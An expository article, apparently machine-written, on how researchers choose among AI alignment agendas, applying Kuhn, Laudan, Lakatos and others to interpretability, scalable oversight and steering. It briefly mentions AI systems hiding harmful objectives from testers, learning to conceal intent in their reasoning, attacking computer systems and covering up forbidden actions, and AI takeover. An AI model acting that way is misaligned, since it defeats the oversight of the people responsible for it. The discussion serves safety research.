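# Choosing between AI alignment research agendas: future promise or present results

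## What it means to choose an alignment research agenda

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The phrase came into use around 2016 among researchers who worried about highly advanced systems that nobody had yet built, and it now also covers the behaviour of the chatbots and software agents that people use every day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states on its alignment team's page, *Alignment*, that it wants future models to "remain helpful, honest, and harmless".

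Hardly anyone objects to an aim as broad as that. The disagreements start with what to work on, and the field has no common theory that would settle them. Researchers follow separate agendas instead. An alignment research agenda is a sustained line of work with its own problem, its own methods and its own account of how the work would help make advanced AI safe. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third yearly map of the field from the group Arb Research, has entries for several dozen. (The compilers chose the word "shallow" themselves: they are specialists in almost none of the entries and spent about two hours on each.)

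Reverse engineering neural networks is one of the best-known alignment research agendas. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set by training, not written by hand, and its developers mostly cannot say why it answers as it does. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network break it into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and check the description by interfering with the component and observing what changes. This is the most ambitious form of interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

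A more mathematical agenda concerns failures too rare to observe. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs will miss the fault about 999 times in 1,000. The researchers hope to write a formal explanation of how the network works and use it to calculate the chance of disaster without first observing one.

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the effort to ensure alignment where it is impossible or impractical for people to directly evaluate what a system does. The hard case is a system more capable than its supervisors. Some researchers train a strong model on feedback from a weaker one to test the limits of weak supervision. Others have two AI systems debate before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is ultimately easier to defend than a false one.

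### The parts of an agenda

An agenda begins with a problem. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility, the readiness of a system to let people shut it down or change it. Two agendas under the same problem compete in a fairly plain sense, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for an agenda on specifying values to be ahead of one on corrigibility.

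An agenda's methods determine what kind of result it produces, such as a theorem, a tool that finds some component inside a network, or a few points of accuracy gained when one model trains another. These different kinds of results are hard to compare.

An agenda needs a theory of change, which states the steps by which its research is meant to make AI safer. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists three steps for supervising strong models with weak ones. First, researchers find techniques that work better than reinforcement learning from human feedback on stronger models. In that standard method, people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rate highly. Second, researchers track whether the new techniques fail as models grow more capable. Third, they keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak oversight and measuring where it breaks. Researchers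 can work on the first step today, but they can do the second only as fast as more capable models arrive, and the third concerns systems that don't exist yet.

An agenda's theory of change rests on assumptions about what future AI systems will be like, and some agendas depend heavily on these assumptions. Steering, for example, is a set of techniques for altering a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a theory of change for steering that is mostly a list of assumptions: that language models might scale up to general intelligence without being very dangerous, that progress is mostly smooth, that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, that it learns roughly human concepts, and several more. Not everyone who works on steering would accept all of these. But anyone who expects steering to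 restrain far more capable systems needs many of them to be true. If they are false, the agenda could produce good results for years and still not help once those systems exist.

### Testing on stand-ins

Nobody can compare the agendas by trying each one on the systems it is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) note in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover do not yet have generally superhuman systems to align.

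Testing would still be difficult once such systems arrived. Jha and colleagues describe a danger in which a system whose objectives conflict with human interests has an incentive to hide them until people can no longer interfere. A safe system and a dangerous one would then both behave well under test. In most sciences, rival frameworks eventually predict different outcomes for an experiment that somebody can run, and the weaker one gradually loses its followers. Alignment agendas may make different predictions only about systems that nobody can run yet, and by the time somebody can, it may be too late to switch agendas.

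So researchers work with substitutes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models or methods on one scale. A proxy task is one that researchers can measure on today's models and expect to track progress towards a goal nobody can test yet. A benchmark can also serve as a proxy task if researchers expect success on it to carry over to that goal. For example, when a small model supervises a larger one, the gap in ability between them stands in for the gap between people and a superhuman system. Even if the measurement is accurate, the comparison may be wrong because superhuman systems may fail in ways that today's larger model does not. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind nonetheless chose to measure their team's progress by empirical feedback on proxy tasks.

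How much such results are worth depends on how closely future systems will resemble present ones, and researchers disagree about this. At one extreme, some think that aligning today's models is most of the job, and that alignment is an ordinary experimental science that will converge as other sciences do. At the other, some think that success on today's models is no evidence about the systems that matter. Most hold a view somewhere in between, and many disputes over agendas come from this disagreement. Even someone who trusts the measurements may find the measured progress insufficient. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which offers its graphs as intuitions, depicts models becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

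Measurement and speculation can't be neatly separated, however. Jha and colleagues, who regard speculativeness as a matter of degree, point out that benchmark scores also need interpreting. People want to know what a model can actually do, but a score covers only part of that, and any judgement about the rest is more speculative than the score itself.

### Accepting an agenda and pursuing one

Choosing an agenda can be rational even when nobody can yet show that it works, because deciding to work on an idea is different from accepting it as true. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977, and Fischer (2025) quotes him on it in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. In the context of acceptance, scientists choose which of several competing theories to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they decide which theories to work on, and these are often "patently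 less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Laudan needed the second context to explain why scientists ever work on a new theory for long enough to let it gather support.

eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Scientific Method* uses an example from physics to distinguish between accepting, using and pursuing a theory. Physicists accept general relativity as the best available description of gravity. Engineers building a bridge use Newton's equations because they are simpler and good enough, although physicists no longer accept them. Other physicists develop string theory, in which particles and forces are vibrations of tiny strings. They do not accept the theory, but they can consistently work on it in the hope that it may one day become acceptable.

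Laudan's distinction applies easily to alignment because he wanted to appraise whole research traditions, including their methods, and an agenda is more like a tradition than a single theory. Accepting an agenda would mean relying on it, for example by trusting its methods enough to release a powerful system. In Fischer's similar example of acceptance, scientists decide whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer in a trial. Pursuing an agenda means devoting the next two years, or the next grant, to developing it. Nobody is in a position to accept any existing agenda as the answer for superhuman systems, so the choice for now is which agenda to pursue.

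According to Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, scientists deciding what to pursue may properly rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for belief. Often they have no evidence yet, because working out how to test the idea is part of the work ahead. Rival ideas can also coexist for longer, since two people can rationally pursue incompatible theories, whereas nobody can accept both. Evidence still counts, and an early success is a good reason to continue. Duerr and Fischer also argue against treating the standards for pursuit as simply weaker standards for acceptance. An idea worth pursuing has to offer the prospect of something valuable, such as a simpler or more unified explanation, and philosophers dispute whether such virtues are grounds for belief at all.

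People who confuse the two stances may dismiss an agenda because it has not yet produced results, but the same reasoning would have justified abandoning almost any young science. Or they may assume that there is some protection against a danger because clever people are working on an agenda that addresses it. The second error is worse here because a developer could act on it.

### Who is choosing

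Whether an agenda is worth pursuing also depends on who would pursue it. Fischer observes that the costs and gains of a project vary with the level at which someone decides. For the head of a laboratory, for example, the cost of an experiment depends on the equipment the laboratory already has.

A single researcher can follow one agenda at a time, perhaps two, and has reasons for choosing it that are unrelated to its general merits, such as the skills she already has and the supervisors who will take her. Garg, writing as a fellowship applicant in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected projects from four fellowship programmes and describes them as "more like a bet than a menu". Senior researchers have made most of these bets before a newcomer arrives, and she chooses among them.

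The choice of agenda depends partly on a team's circumstances. A team inside a company has colleagues, private access to models and responsibility for products. Nanda and colleagues choose problems by their comparative advantage, so they may leave an important problem to others. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed course partly because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. A university group with the same opinion of reverse engineering would not have that duty and might reasonably continue with the long-term agenda.

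Duerr and Fischer compare the choice of scientific ideas with health economics, where officials decide which programmes should share a limited budget. The comparison fits funders better than researchers, because a funder with doubts about an agenda can still give it a tenth of the money, while a researcher can hardly give it a tenth of a career. A funder and a researcher may therefore agree on every fact about an agenda and still be right to decide differently.

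### When "alignment" means different things

Unlike in the cases so far, people choosing between agendas often have different goals. This is the main point of a paper by Jha and colleagues, subtitled *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, which separates three ideals that are all called alignment. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers and users want. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen an undesirable trend in society. For example, a recommender system may feed addiction while working just as its designers wished. Takeover avoidance concerns what a highly capable future system is really optimising for, and whether it would bring about outcomes that people do not want and could not reverse.

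These ideals can conflict over a single piece of engineering. Research that makes language models state fewer falsehoods, for example, is progress by the standard of task reliability, and it also serves social judiciousness because the models spread less misinformation. Someone concerned with takeover may still object to it unless specific countermeasures come with it, because it makes models more competent. A model with a better grasp of the facts, including facts about its own situation, may be better able to scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues do not measure this effect but list its size as a question for future experiments, and it could turn out to be small.

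Another of their cases concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can train a model until that text contains nothing objectionable. This training improves the visible behaviour but may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to conceal its intent.

Jha and colleagues partly accept the objection that such conflicts are rare and that most safety work helps everybody. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of usefulness. But they have found no published argument that the ideals are compatible in general, and even a few real conflicts make it hard to rank agendas by a single score. A fall in the rate of false statements would count in favour of one agenda but be irrelevant to another, or even count against it.

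The disagreement is about predictions as well as values. Jha and colleagues remark that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one must mostly think it implausible. That belief about the future may be right or wrong, but nobody can test it directly at present, and the same is true of the beliefs behind the rival agendas.

An agenda's promise is the reasons to expect that further work on it will produce good results. Anyone choosing between agendas therefore has to ask whether promise can justify preferring one agenda to a rival with better results today, or whether such a choice ultimately rests on faith, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn held. Because researchers must work for years before any result is decisive, they also have to ask what should count as a sign of progress in the meantime.

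## Kuhn's argument that such choices rest on promise and faith

The idea that such a choice rests on faith comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which examines how scientists come to abandon one way of doing science for another. Kuhn uses the word "paradigm" for the shared theory, methods and model solutions that guide a mature science. A paradigm starts from an achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that draws people away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. Most scientists spend their careers on those problems, doing what Kuhn calls normal science. Sometimes problems go unsolved for so long that people lose confidence in the paradigm and somebody proposes a replacement, and Kuhn asked why anyone would adopt it.

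Kuhn's favourite example is astronomy. In Ptolemy's ancient system, the Sun and planets circle a stationary Earth. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets move around the Sun. He was right about that, but Kuhn is interested in what an astronomer could have known in, say, 1560.

### Why the record of solved problems does not decide

Kuhn thinks the two camps in a dispute never fully agree on which problems matter or what counts as a solution. Each does well on its own list of problems, so they cannot settle the dispute by counting how many each has solved. Newton's theory described gravitational attraction without giving a cause for it, and many of his contemporaries rejected the theory because they thought a science of motion had to supply one. Lavoisier's chemistry, which explained burning by oxygen, could not explain why metals are so alike, although the older theory,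 which explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, had done so.

A new theory also tends to do poorly on the problems that both sides recognise. Copernicus's theory predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's and did not directly improve the calendar. It also overturned the accepted explanation of motion on Earth without replacing it. The evidence that now seems to favour Copernicus came later. Astronomers first saw the phases of Venus through a telescope some sixty years after his death, and Foucault's pendulum, which shows the Earth turning, dates from the nineteenth century.

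Kuhn thinks the decisive evidence for a new paradigm normally comes late, because the people who produce it have usually adopted the paradigm already. Kepler made Sun-centred astronomy accurate because he was a Copernican. If everyone had waited for accurate tables before taking Copernicus seriously, nobody would have had a reason to compute them. Kuhn concludes that there would have been very few scientific revolutions if hard-headed people had judged every new paradigm only by the problems it had solved so far.

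Kuhn argues that scientists choosing between paradigms are deciding which one should guide research on problems that neither has solved. They have to decide "less on past achievement than on future promise", and those who adopt the new paradigm early must often do so even though the older one has the better record. Kuhn writes that "a decision of that kind can only be made on faith."

Kuhn still thinks this faith needs some basis. The old paradigm has usually run into a crisis, which gives people a reason to look elsewhere, and something must persuade at least a few of them that this particular proposal is on the right track. Sometimes that is only a feeling that the new theory is neater, and in Kepler's case sun worship helped. The first supporters then develop the idea until there are arguments that can persuade everybody else. But Kuhn also concedes that scientists who desert a tradition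 on aesthetic grounds alone often turn out to have been misled. This matters to anyone who wants to use his argument as advice, because histories of successful revolutions contain little about people who put their faith in other theories.

### Five values that guide without settling

Critics complained that Kuhn had reduced science to "mob psychology". He answered them in his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* by listing five things that scientists rightly want from a theory. It should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with accepted theories of related matters. It should have broad scope, reaching well beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, revealing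 new phenomena or new relations among known ones.

Kuhn says he agrees entirely with the traditional view that these criteria play a vital role, but he denies that they dictate an answer. Each criterion is imprecise, so two competent people can apply it differently, and the criteria often conflict with one another.

Astronomy shows both difficulties. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones, water pumps and the drift of clouds by assuming that the Earth stood still at the centre. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about the same labour in either. But explaining the general pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, took one circle per planet in Copernicus's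 system and two in Ptolemy's. Kepler and Galileo cared about the simpler explanation, while most professional astronomers, whose job was to compute positions, would more naturally have cared about the labour of calculation.

McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, argues that the early Copernicans had something better than taste to go on, which Kuhn had denied in an earlier book. Venus and Mercury never stray far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy could reproduce this only by stipulating that the centre of each planet's smaller circle always lies on the line between Earth and Sun. In Copernicus's system it follows from the fact that both planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's own orbit. His system also explains the planets' apparent backward motions, whose size and frequency are what an observer on the third planet should expect to see. According to McMullin, a theory that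 makes causal sense of several such facts is more likely to be true than one that has to assume them, and this advantage is not a matter of elegance.

McMullin seems to be right, so "faith" is too strong a word for Kuhn's own best example. An astronomer in 1560 had a reason to take the new system seriously before it became any more accurate. He could still have found that reason insufficient, given how badly a moving Earth fitted the rest of physics.

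Part of the difficulty also disappears once we ask what the astronomer was deciding. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, point out that the passage about future promise must concern what Laudan called pursuit, since a barely developed theory is not ready to be accepted. They object that Kuhn conflates believing that a theory is the best available with deciding that it is the best one for oneself to work on. He also neglects a third judgement, that a theory deserves somebody's effort, though not necessarily one's own. This judgement is much easier to share, since even an astronomer who kept to Ptolemy's theory could have made it about Copernicus's without contradicting himself.

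### The puzzle of promise

In *The Puzzle of Promise, aka "Kuhn's Problem"* (2024), the philosopher Chris Haufe asks how the choice of a paradigm can be rational if scientists make it in defiance of the evidence from problem-solving. He calls this the puzzle of promise and does not think that the five values solve it. He thinks that Kuhn's later work contains the materials for a solution, but that Kuhn himself always regarded the choice as arational, meaning not governed by reason at all.

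Haufe develops his own solution in his book *Fruitfulness* (2024), which Schindler and Duerr (2025) summarise chapter by chapter and then criticise in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*. Haufe first objects that Kuhn gives no good reason why the five values, such as simplicity and scope, should make anyone confident in a theory's future. The only rationale he can find in Kuhn is that the scientific community rewards people for satisfying these criteria. But a community might reward anything, and if it rewarded hilarious theories, hilarity would be a sign of promise too.

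In Haufe's view, a new framework is promising because it presents a family of problems as having the same structure, so that a method for solving one gives people a way to attack the rest. For example, Newton's treatment of a planet on an elliptical orbit also applies to bodies whose orbits follow any other conic section, such as a parabola. People can see that these cases are probably solvable before anyone has solved them all.

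Haufe finds the same thing in seventeenth-century mathematics. Early results were unsatisfactory by any strict standard, but they showed able mathematicians how to tackle new problems decades before the calculus systematized the methods. Haufe considers an idea fruitful when it unexpectedly produces several such families. In his view, fruitfulness justifies using an idea, which does not require believing it.

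This improves on faith because a researcher can check an immature agenda for a small solved problem whose solution looks as if it will transfer. But Schindler and Duerr make several objections, some of them serious.

Kuhn repeatedly denied that theory change is irrational and meant to present science as the best example of a rational enterprise. Schindler and Duerr read him as thinking there could be several rational ways to choose a theory. If they are right, Haufe partly created his own puzzle, though he had some excuse, since Kuhn does use the word "faith" in *Structure*.

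They also object to Haufe's insistence that solved problems do not explain promise. Hardly anyone would disagree if he means only that solved problems are not the whole explanation, but he is plainly wrong if he means that they contribute nothing, because early successes give scientists ordinary inductive reasons to expect more. Kuhn's own account requires a few early examples, since he described a new paradigm's initial success as "largely a promise of success" that people discover in selected, incomplete examples.

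The most damaging objection is that Haufe never explains what makes a problem solvable. He avoids talk of empirical fit as well as truth, though one would expect a solution to involve fitting the evidence. He holds instead that scientists impose a structure on their problems, and that the validity of an analogy between two problems depends largely on agreement among practitioners.

Researchers may all agree that experiments in which a small model supervises a larger one pose the same kind of problem as supervising superhuman systems. That agreement may organise years of useful work, but it will not make such systems any easier to supervise. An early success is evidence of promise only to the extent that the two problems are really alike, and people who doubt such experiments dispute that they are.

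### What changes when the subject is alignment

Kuhn was writing about mature sciences, such as astronomy, that already had a paradigm. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he argues that rejecting one paradigm always means accepting another at the same time, so scientists compare the two with each other as well as with nature. Alignment arguably has no established paradigm comparable to Ptolemaic astronomy. Training on human ratings, the standard method for today's models, might seem to be one, but few people would call it an established solution for systems that their supervisors cannot evaluate.

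This makes the choice easier to defend in one respect, because there is less evidence to defy. The early Copernican gave up a system that had worked for centuries, while someone who picks an unproven alignment agenda is mostly passing over other unproven agendas. But she also lacks the guidance of a crisis, in which researchers can learn from an established theory's failures which problems a replacement has to solve. Without an established theory, they may not even agree on what those problems are.

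Kuhn's account of what happens before a science has its first paradigm fits alignment better. Before Newton, several schools of optics each had their own theory of light and their own favourite observations. Every writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. In such a period, according to Kuhn, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within a school. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure progress in alignment as a whole, because it suggests that researchers in each agenda will keep reporting advances by their own standards without impressing researchers in the others.

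The other difference is time. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, and Newton's work took more than fifty years to gain general acceptance on the Continent. These delays did little harm. Kuhn counts freedom from urgency among the reasons science works so well, because a scientist, unlike an engineer or many doctors, can leave a pressing problem alone until the tools for solving it exist. Like engineers, alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems within years may have to choose a problem because it is urgent, and an agenda that would succeed in eighty years may be of no use to them. Kuhn's history therefore supports patience with immature ideas only when there is time for it. How much a deadline should alter the choice is a separate question.

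### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Many alignment researchers use Kuhn's vocabulary and call their field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, which works on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it is for something to be an agent), gives a typical definition in *Pre-paradigmatic*. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for working on them.

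*Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that researchers deliberately build consensus. It argues that because alignment does not follow the standard scientific method, researchers may disagree even about which agendas could work. It says they should therefore state the assumptions behind each framework more clearly, explain the frameworks better, attack them to find weak points, and hold conferences on their foundations.

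Others in the field think this gets the order wrong, because they read Kuhn as saying that a paradigm comes from someone's impressive result rather than from discussion. They think a researcher should find out which problems the other camps consider important, then solve one of them with her own methods.

Kuhn's text supports this second reading. He writes that paradigms "gain their status because they are more successful than their competitors" at solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. His example is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as leading experimenters. One school thought of electricity as a fluid, and several of its members tried to bottle it. This led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge, which nobody could properly explain until Benjamin Franklin did. His explanation did more than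 any other argument to get his theory generally adopted, even though the theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn also remarks that people stop worrying about whether their field is a science once they agree about what it has accomplished, and that a definition of science cannot end that worry.

Still, the advice works only if there is a puzzle that every camp wants solved, as the Leyden jar was for electricians of all schools. In alignment, a result that pleases people who want reliable products may mean little to people who fear an AI takeover, and may even worry them. The two groups would probably have to discuss some of their assumptions explicitly just to find a problem that both want solved.

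In *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, Nora Ammann asks what kind of problem alignment is, which strategies for gaining knowledge look promising, and what each strategy must assume to work. She describes three ways to learn about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can experiment on current systems and hope that the lessons carry over. They can reason about idealised agents, at the risk that their conclusions won't apply to anything real. Or they can study intelligence where it already occurs, in animals, brains and societies. Camps that disagree about these strategies will not be impressed by the same results, so their disagreement comes before any choice between two theories.

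The label may not suit the whole field. The philosopher Dung argues that at least some strands of empirical alignment research are unified and distinctive enough for philosophers of science to study fruitfully. But in *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth wonder what a paradigm would be in agent foundations, which is more like mathematics than science. Such a paradigm might just be a set of methods that people agree will solve problems.

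Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks, already has a paradigm. Its researchers inherited it from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of mind through simple artificial networks. They adopted the ideas that a network represents things, that it can spread one representation over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap in the same neurons. They also adopted methods, such as disabling part of a model to see what changes, as neuroscientists do with brains.

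Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, it was enough to show that networks contained any understandable structure. Researchers then had to deal with the many neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with a study of how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Its main tool became the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that researchers hope are meaningful. In Sharkey's judgement, this wave was also in crisis by mid-2025. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders split features that smaller ones had treated as single, and attempts to use the features in practice had given mixed results.

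The argument has weak points, some of which Sharkey admits. He calls the question subjective and accepts that interpretability may well look pre-paradigmatic if one regards it as a branch of machine learning. One commenter objected that scientists in almost every field disable things to see what happens, so the parallel with neuroscience proves little. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues that the same methods would fail to reveal how a microprocessor works, even though people understand microprocessors completely. It likens such research to the nearly random collecting of facts that Kuhn found in immature sciences. Sharkey is not enthusiastic about the inherited paradigm either, and notes that computational neuroscience has made little progress in understanding brains. The two sides differ mainly over whether a poor paradigm counts as a paradigm. When another commenter asked what researchers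 should do differently depending on the answer, Sharkey was not sure that it mattered much.

Sharkey's proposed way out of the crisis, parameter decomposition, is more useful here than the label because it puts researchers in roughly the position of Kuhn's astronomers. It divides up a network's weights, the numbers set by training, whereas a sparse autoencoder divides up the network's activity. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of components that each do one job, so that most can be switched off for any given input without changing the output. For instance, a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should make no difference to a question about tax. Sharkey argues that this would supply the missing definition, since a feature would be whatever property of the input activates a particular component. The components must also add up to the original weights, so none can be missing.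 A commenter replied, however, that researchers might still end up with one large component they cannot explain.

In mid-2025 the method was not scalable or robust enough for anyone to show that it resolved these problems in practice, and Sharkey stressed that it resolved them only "in theory". Researchers who moved to it then were choosing promise over the older method's longer record of results. But they could say which of the older method's failures it was supposed to fix and why it might do so, and further experiments could prove them wrong.

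## The view that promise can be judged by reasons

Kuhn argued that early choices between paradigms rest on promise and, in the end, on faith. Several later philosophers agree that these choices rest on promise, but think people can give reasons for judging an idea promising, which others can check and dispute. They have proposed criteria for judging an idea before most of the work on it has been done. Their examples come mainly from physics, chemistry and geology, but the criteria suggest fairly definite questions about an alignment agenda.

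### Predictions that nobody else made

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the members of a programme share a hard core of claims that they refuse to give up, and they combine it with auxiliary assumptions they are willing to change. For example, an astronomer who wants to predict what she will see tonight has to combine Newton's laws with assumptions about the planets' positions and masses. If a planet then strays from its predicted path, she can keep the laws and look for an unknown body pulling on it. Lakatos thought this was reasonable. Every theory has unsolved problems at every stage, so scientists who dropped a theory at its first failure would soon have none left.

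Lakatos judges a programme by what the changes achieve. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its earlier versions nor its rivals predicted, and some of these predictions come true. Halley used Newton's theory to work out a comet's orbit from part of its path, and decades later the comet returned when and where he had predicted. A programme is degenerating if it yields no new predictions, or only false ones. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they explained the failure afterwards, as they did their other failures.

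A researcher applying this test to an alignment agenda would go through its history and note what it led people to expect, whether anyone else expected the same, and whether it happened. She would also look at how its supporters dealt with setbacks. For example, when larger sparse autoencoders split what smaller ones had represented as single features, a supporter could reply that features exist at several levels of detail. Lakatos would not object to the reply itself, but he would ask what researchers could predict from it. The reply would strengthen the case for the agenda if they could use it to say in advance which features will split next, and those features did split. The case would weaken if the reply only made the result look less awkward and the next setback needed another reply of the same kind.

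The test needs a track record, though, and a young agenda hardly has one. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, recalls McMullin's distinction between a theory's proven fertility, meaning its success so far in opening up new areas and dealing with anomalies, and its untested potential for further development. Anyone deciding what to work on next cares about the untested potential. Lichtenstein allows that past fertility may sometimes be evidence of more to come, but that evidence is inconclusive, because an old agenda can have a strong record and nothing left to find.

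### The rate of solving problems

Laudan held that scientists should decide whether to accept a research tradition by how effectively it solves problems now, but whether to pursue it by how quickly it has been improving. He thought it was always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals, even if they still solve problems more effectively.

Laudan gives Galileo's physics as an example. Aristotle's followers could solve many more problems than Galileo could, but later scientists took Galileo seriously because in a short time he had solved several that no one else could. John Dalton's atomic theory is a similar example. It faced serious anomalies and was far less successful overall than the established chemistry of affinities between substances. But it predicted that substances combine in fixed proportions and in simple multiples of them, which the older chemistry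 did not.

Someone comparing alignment agendas this way would ask what each had solved in the past year and give little weight to a long list of results from five years ago. This is fairer to newer agendas than counting everything an agenda has ever done. It also gives supporters of an older agenda a reason to worry before its results stop.

Duerr and Fischer object that progress can be slow because few people are working on an idea. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from roughly 1925 to 1955, when most physicists worked on other things, and revived in the later 1950s. If a high rate of progress were necessary to justify pursuit, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing during those thirty years. Laudan can partly escape this objection because he claimed only that a higher rate is enough to justify pursuit, not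 that it is necessary. But then his criterion can't be used to judge slow agendas, which are the ones people argue about.

Speed alone is probably not enough either. Lichtenstein points out that a programme which promises to solve many new but uninteresting problems is less worth pursuing than one with a more important focus. In alignment, the speed may also come from outside the agenda. If researchers have two AI systems debate before a judge, their results may improve every year merely because companies keep releasing better models. Dividing results by the number of researchers would roughly correct for an agenda's popularity, but not for better models. To correct for those, researchers would have to run the old method on the new models and see how much better the new method does.

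### Fertility, viability and potential coherence

The philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt noticed that scientists constantly appeal to the promise of theories, but philosophers had said little about how to assess it. In *Indices of Theory Promise* (1992), she described several signs of promise. Summaries of her view usually give two of them, empirical fertility and conceptual viability. Roughly, a theory worth pursuing should lead to new things to find out about the world, and its ideas should be coherent enough to work with.

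In *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (1988), Whitt had already considered three ways a theory's ideas can improve: scientists can refine its concepts, borrow concepts from theories in other fields, or bring different kinds of facts under the same explanation. She gives experiments a crucial part in this, so the conceptual work belongs alongside them rather than in a separate stage beforehand.

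Her two signs can conflict, as they do for the reverse engineering of neural networks. The agenda has been fertile, since people keep finding structures inside networks that nobody deliberately put there, but its concepts are less well developed, since it still lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature. On Whitt's approach, the definition that parameter decomposition offers would therefore count in that method's favour, and the ideas borrowed from neuroscience would be an asset if they prove useful in their new field.

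Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer start from the philosopher Laurence BonJour's theory of knowledge, in which beliefs justify one another by fitting together. A coherent set of beliefs is consistent, has many connections among its parts and leaves few facts unexplained. New theories usually do badly by this standard, so Šešelja and Straßer ask whether a theory is potentially coherent. They compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which people don't fault for lacking colour if it already shows a way of handling depth not found in any finished painting.

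They look for four things. The theory should explain something important that its rivals cannot explain, or can explain only by creating new difficulties. Its claims should be connected to each other, with a few assumptions supporting most of the rest of the theory, and to established theories in other fields. Consistency counts in its favour, but a theory can be worth pursuing without it. Niels Bohr built his model of the atom on principles that contradicted each other, and physicists were right to continue with it. Finally, the theory should have a programmatic character, meaning that its supporters have methods for continuing despite its problems and for gradually solving them.

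Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift illustrates how these considerations work together. It explained why similar fossils occur on opposite sides of an ocean. His opponents had to suppose that land bridges had once joined the continents, which conflicted with what geologists knew about the Earth's crust. Wegener could not say what moved the continents, and many geologists thought that nothing could push them through a solid ocean floor. Šešelja and Straßer still judge that the theory was worth pursuing in the 1920s, because there were ways to investigate what moved the continents. By the early 1930s, after expeditions to take measurements, the Dutch geologist Vening Meinesz was certain that slow currents flow inside the Earth. Šešelja and Straßer contrast Wegener with Immanuel Velikovsky, who explained the parting of the Red Sea by a near collision with Venus. Velikovsky also contradicted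 accepted physics, but he had no important explanation to offset that and no sound method for further research.

The fourth requirement is probably the most useful for alignment. One agenda aims to calculate the chance of failures too rare to observe, which ordinary testing cannot do, but it is far from working on a large model. Šešelja and Straßer would not count that distance against it. They would ask its researchers for a plan to get there, such as a series of increasingly large networks, with an account of what makes each step hard and what they plan to try. A plan is enough for Šešelja and Straßer at the beginning, but after some years they expect the researchers to have carried out part of it.

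All these criteria were designed for theories, whose purpose is to explain. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that whether an idea is worth pursuing depends on the goals and on who pursues it, and the answer may change when the goals include practical and ethical ones. An alignment agenda could score well on explanation, connections and method, and produce an excellent science of neural networks, without making any AI system safer. To judge it as an alignment agenda, evaluators must also examine its theory of change.

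### Weighing virtues against costs

Duerr and Fischer try to combine these considerations into one account. They begin with a list of qualities that make a theory good, which is close to Kuhn's five but adds explanatory power. In their account, the benefit of pursuing an idea is the prospect of a theory with these qualities. Pursuing it can also bring side benefits, such as a new measurement technique, that remain even if the idea fails.

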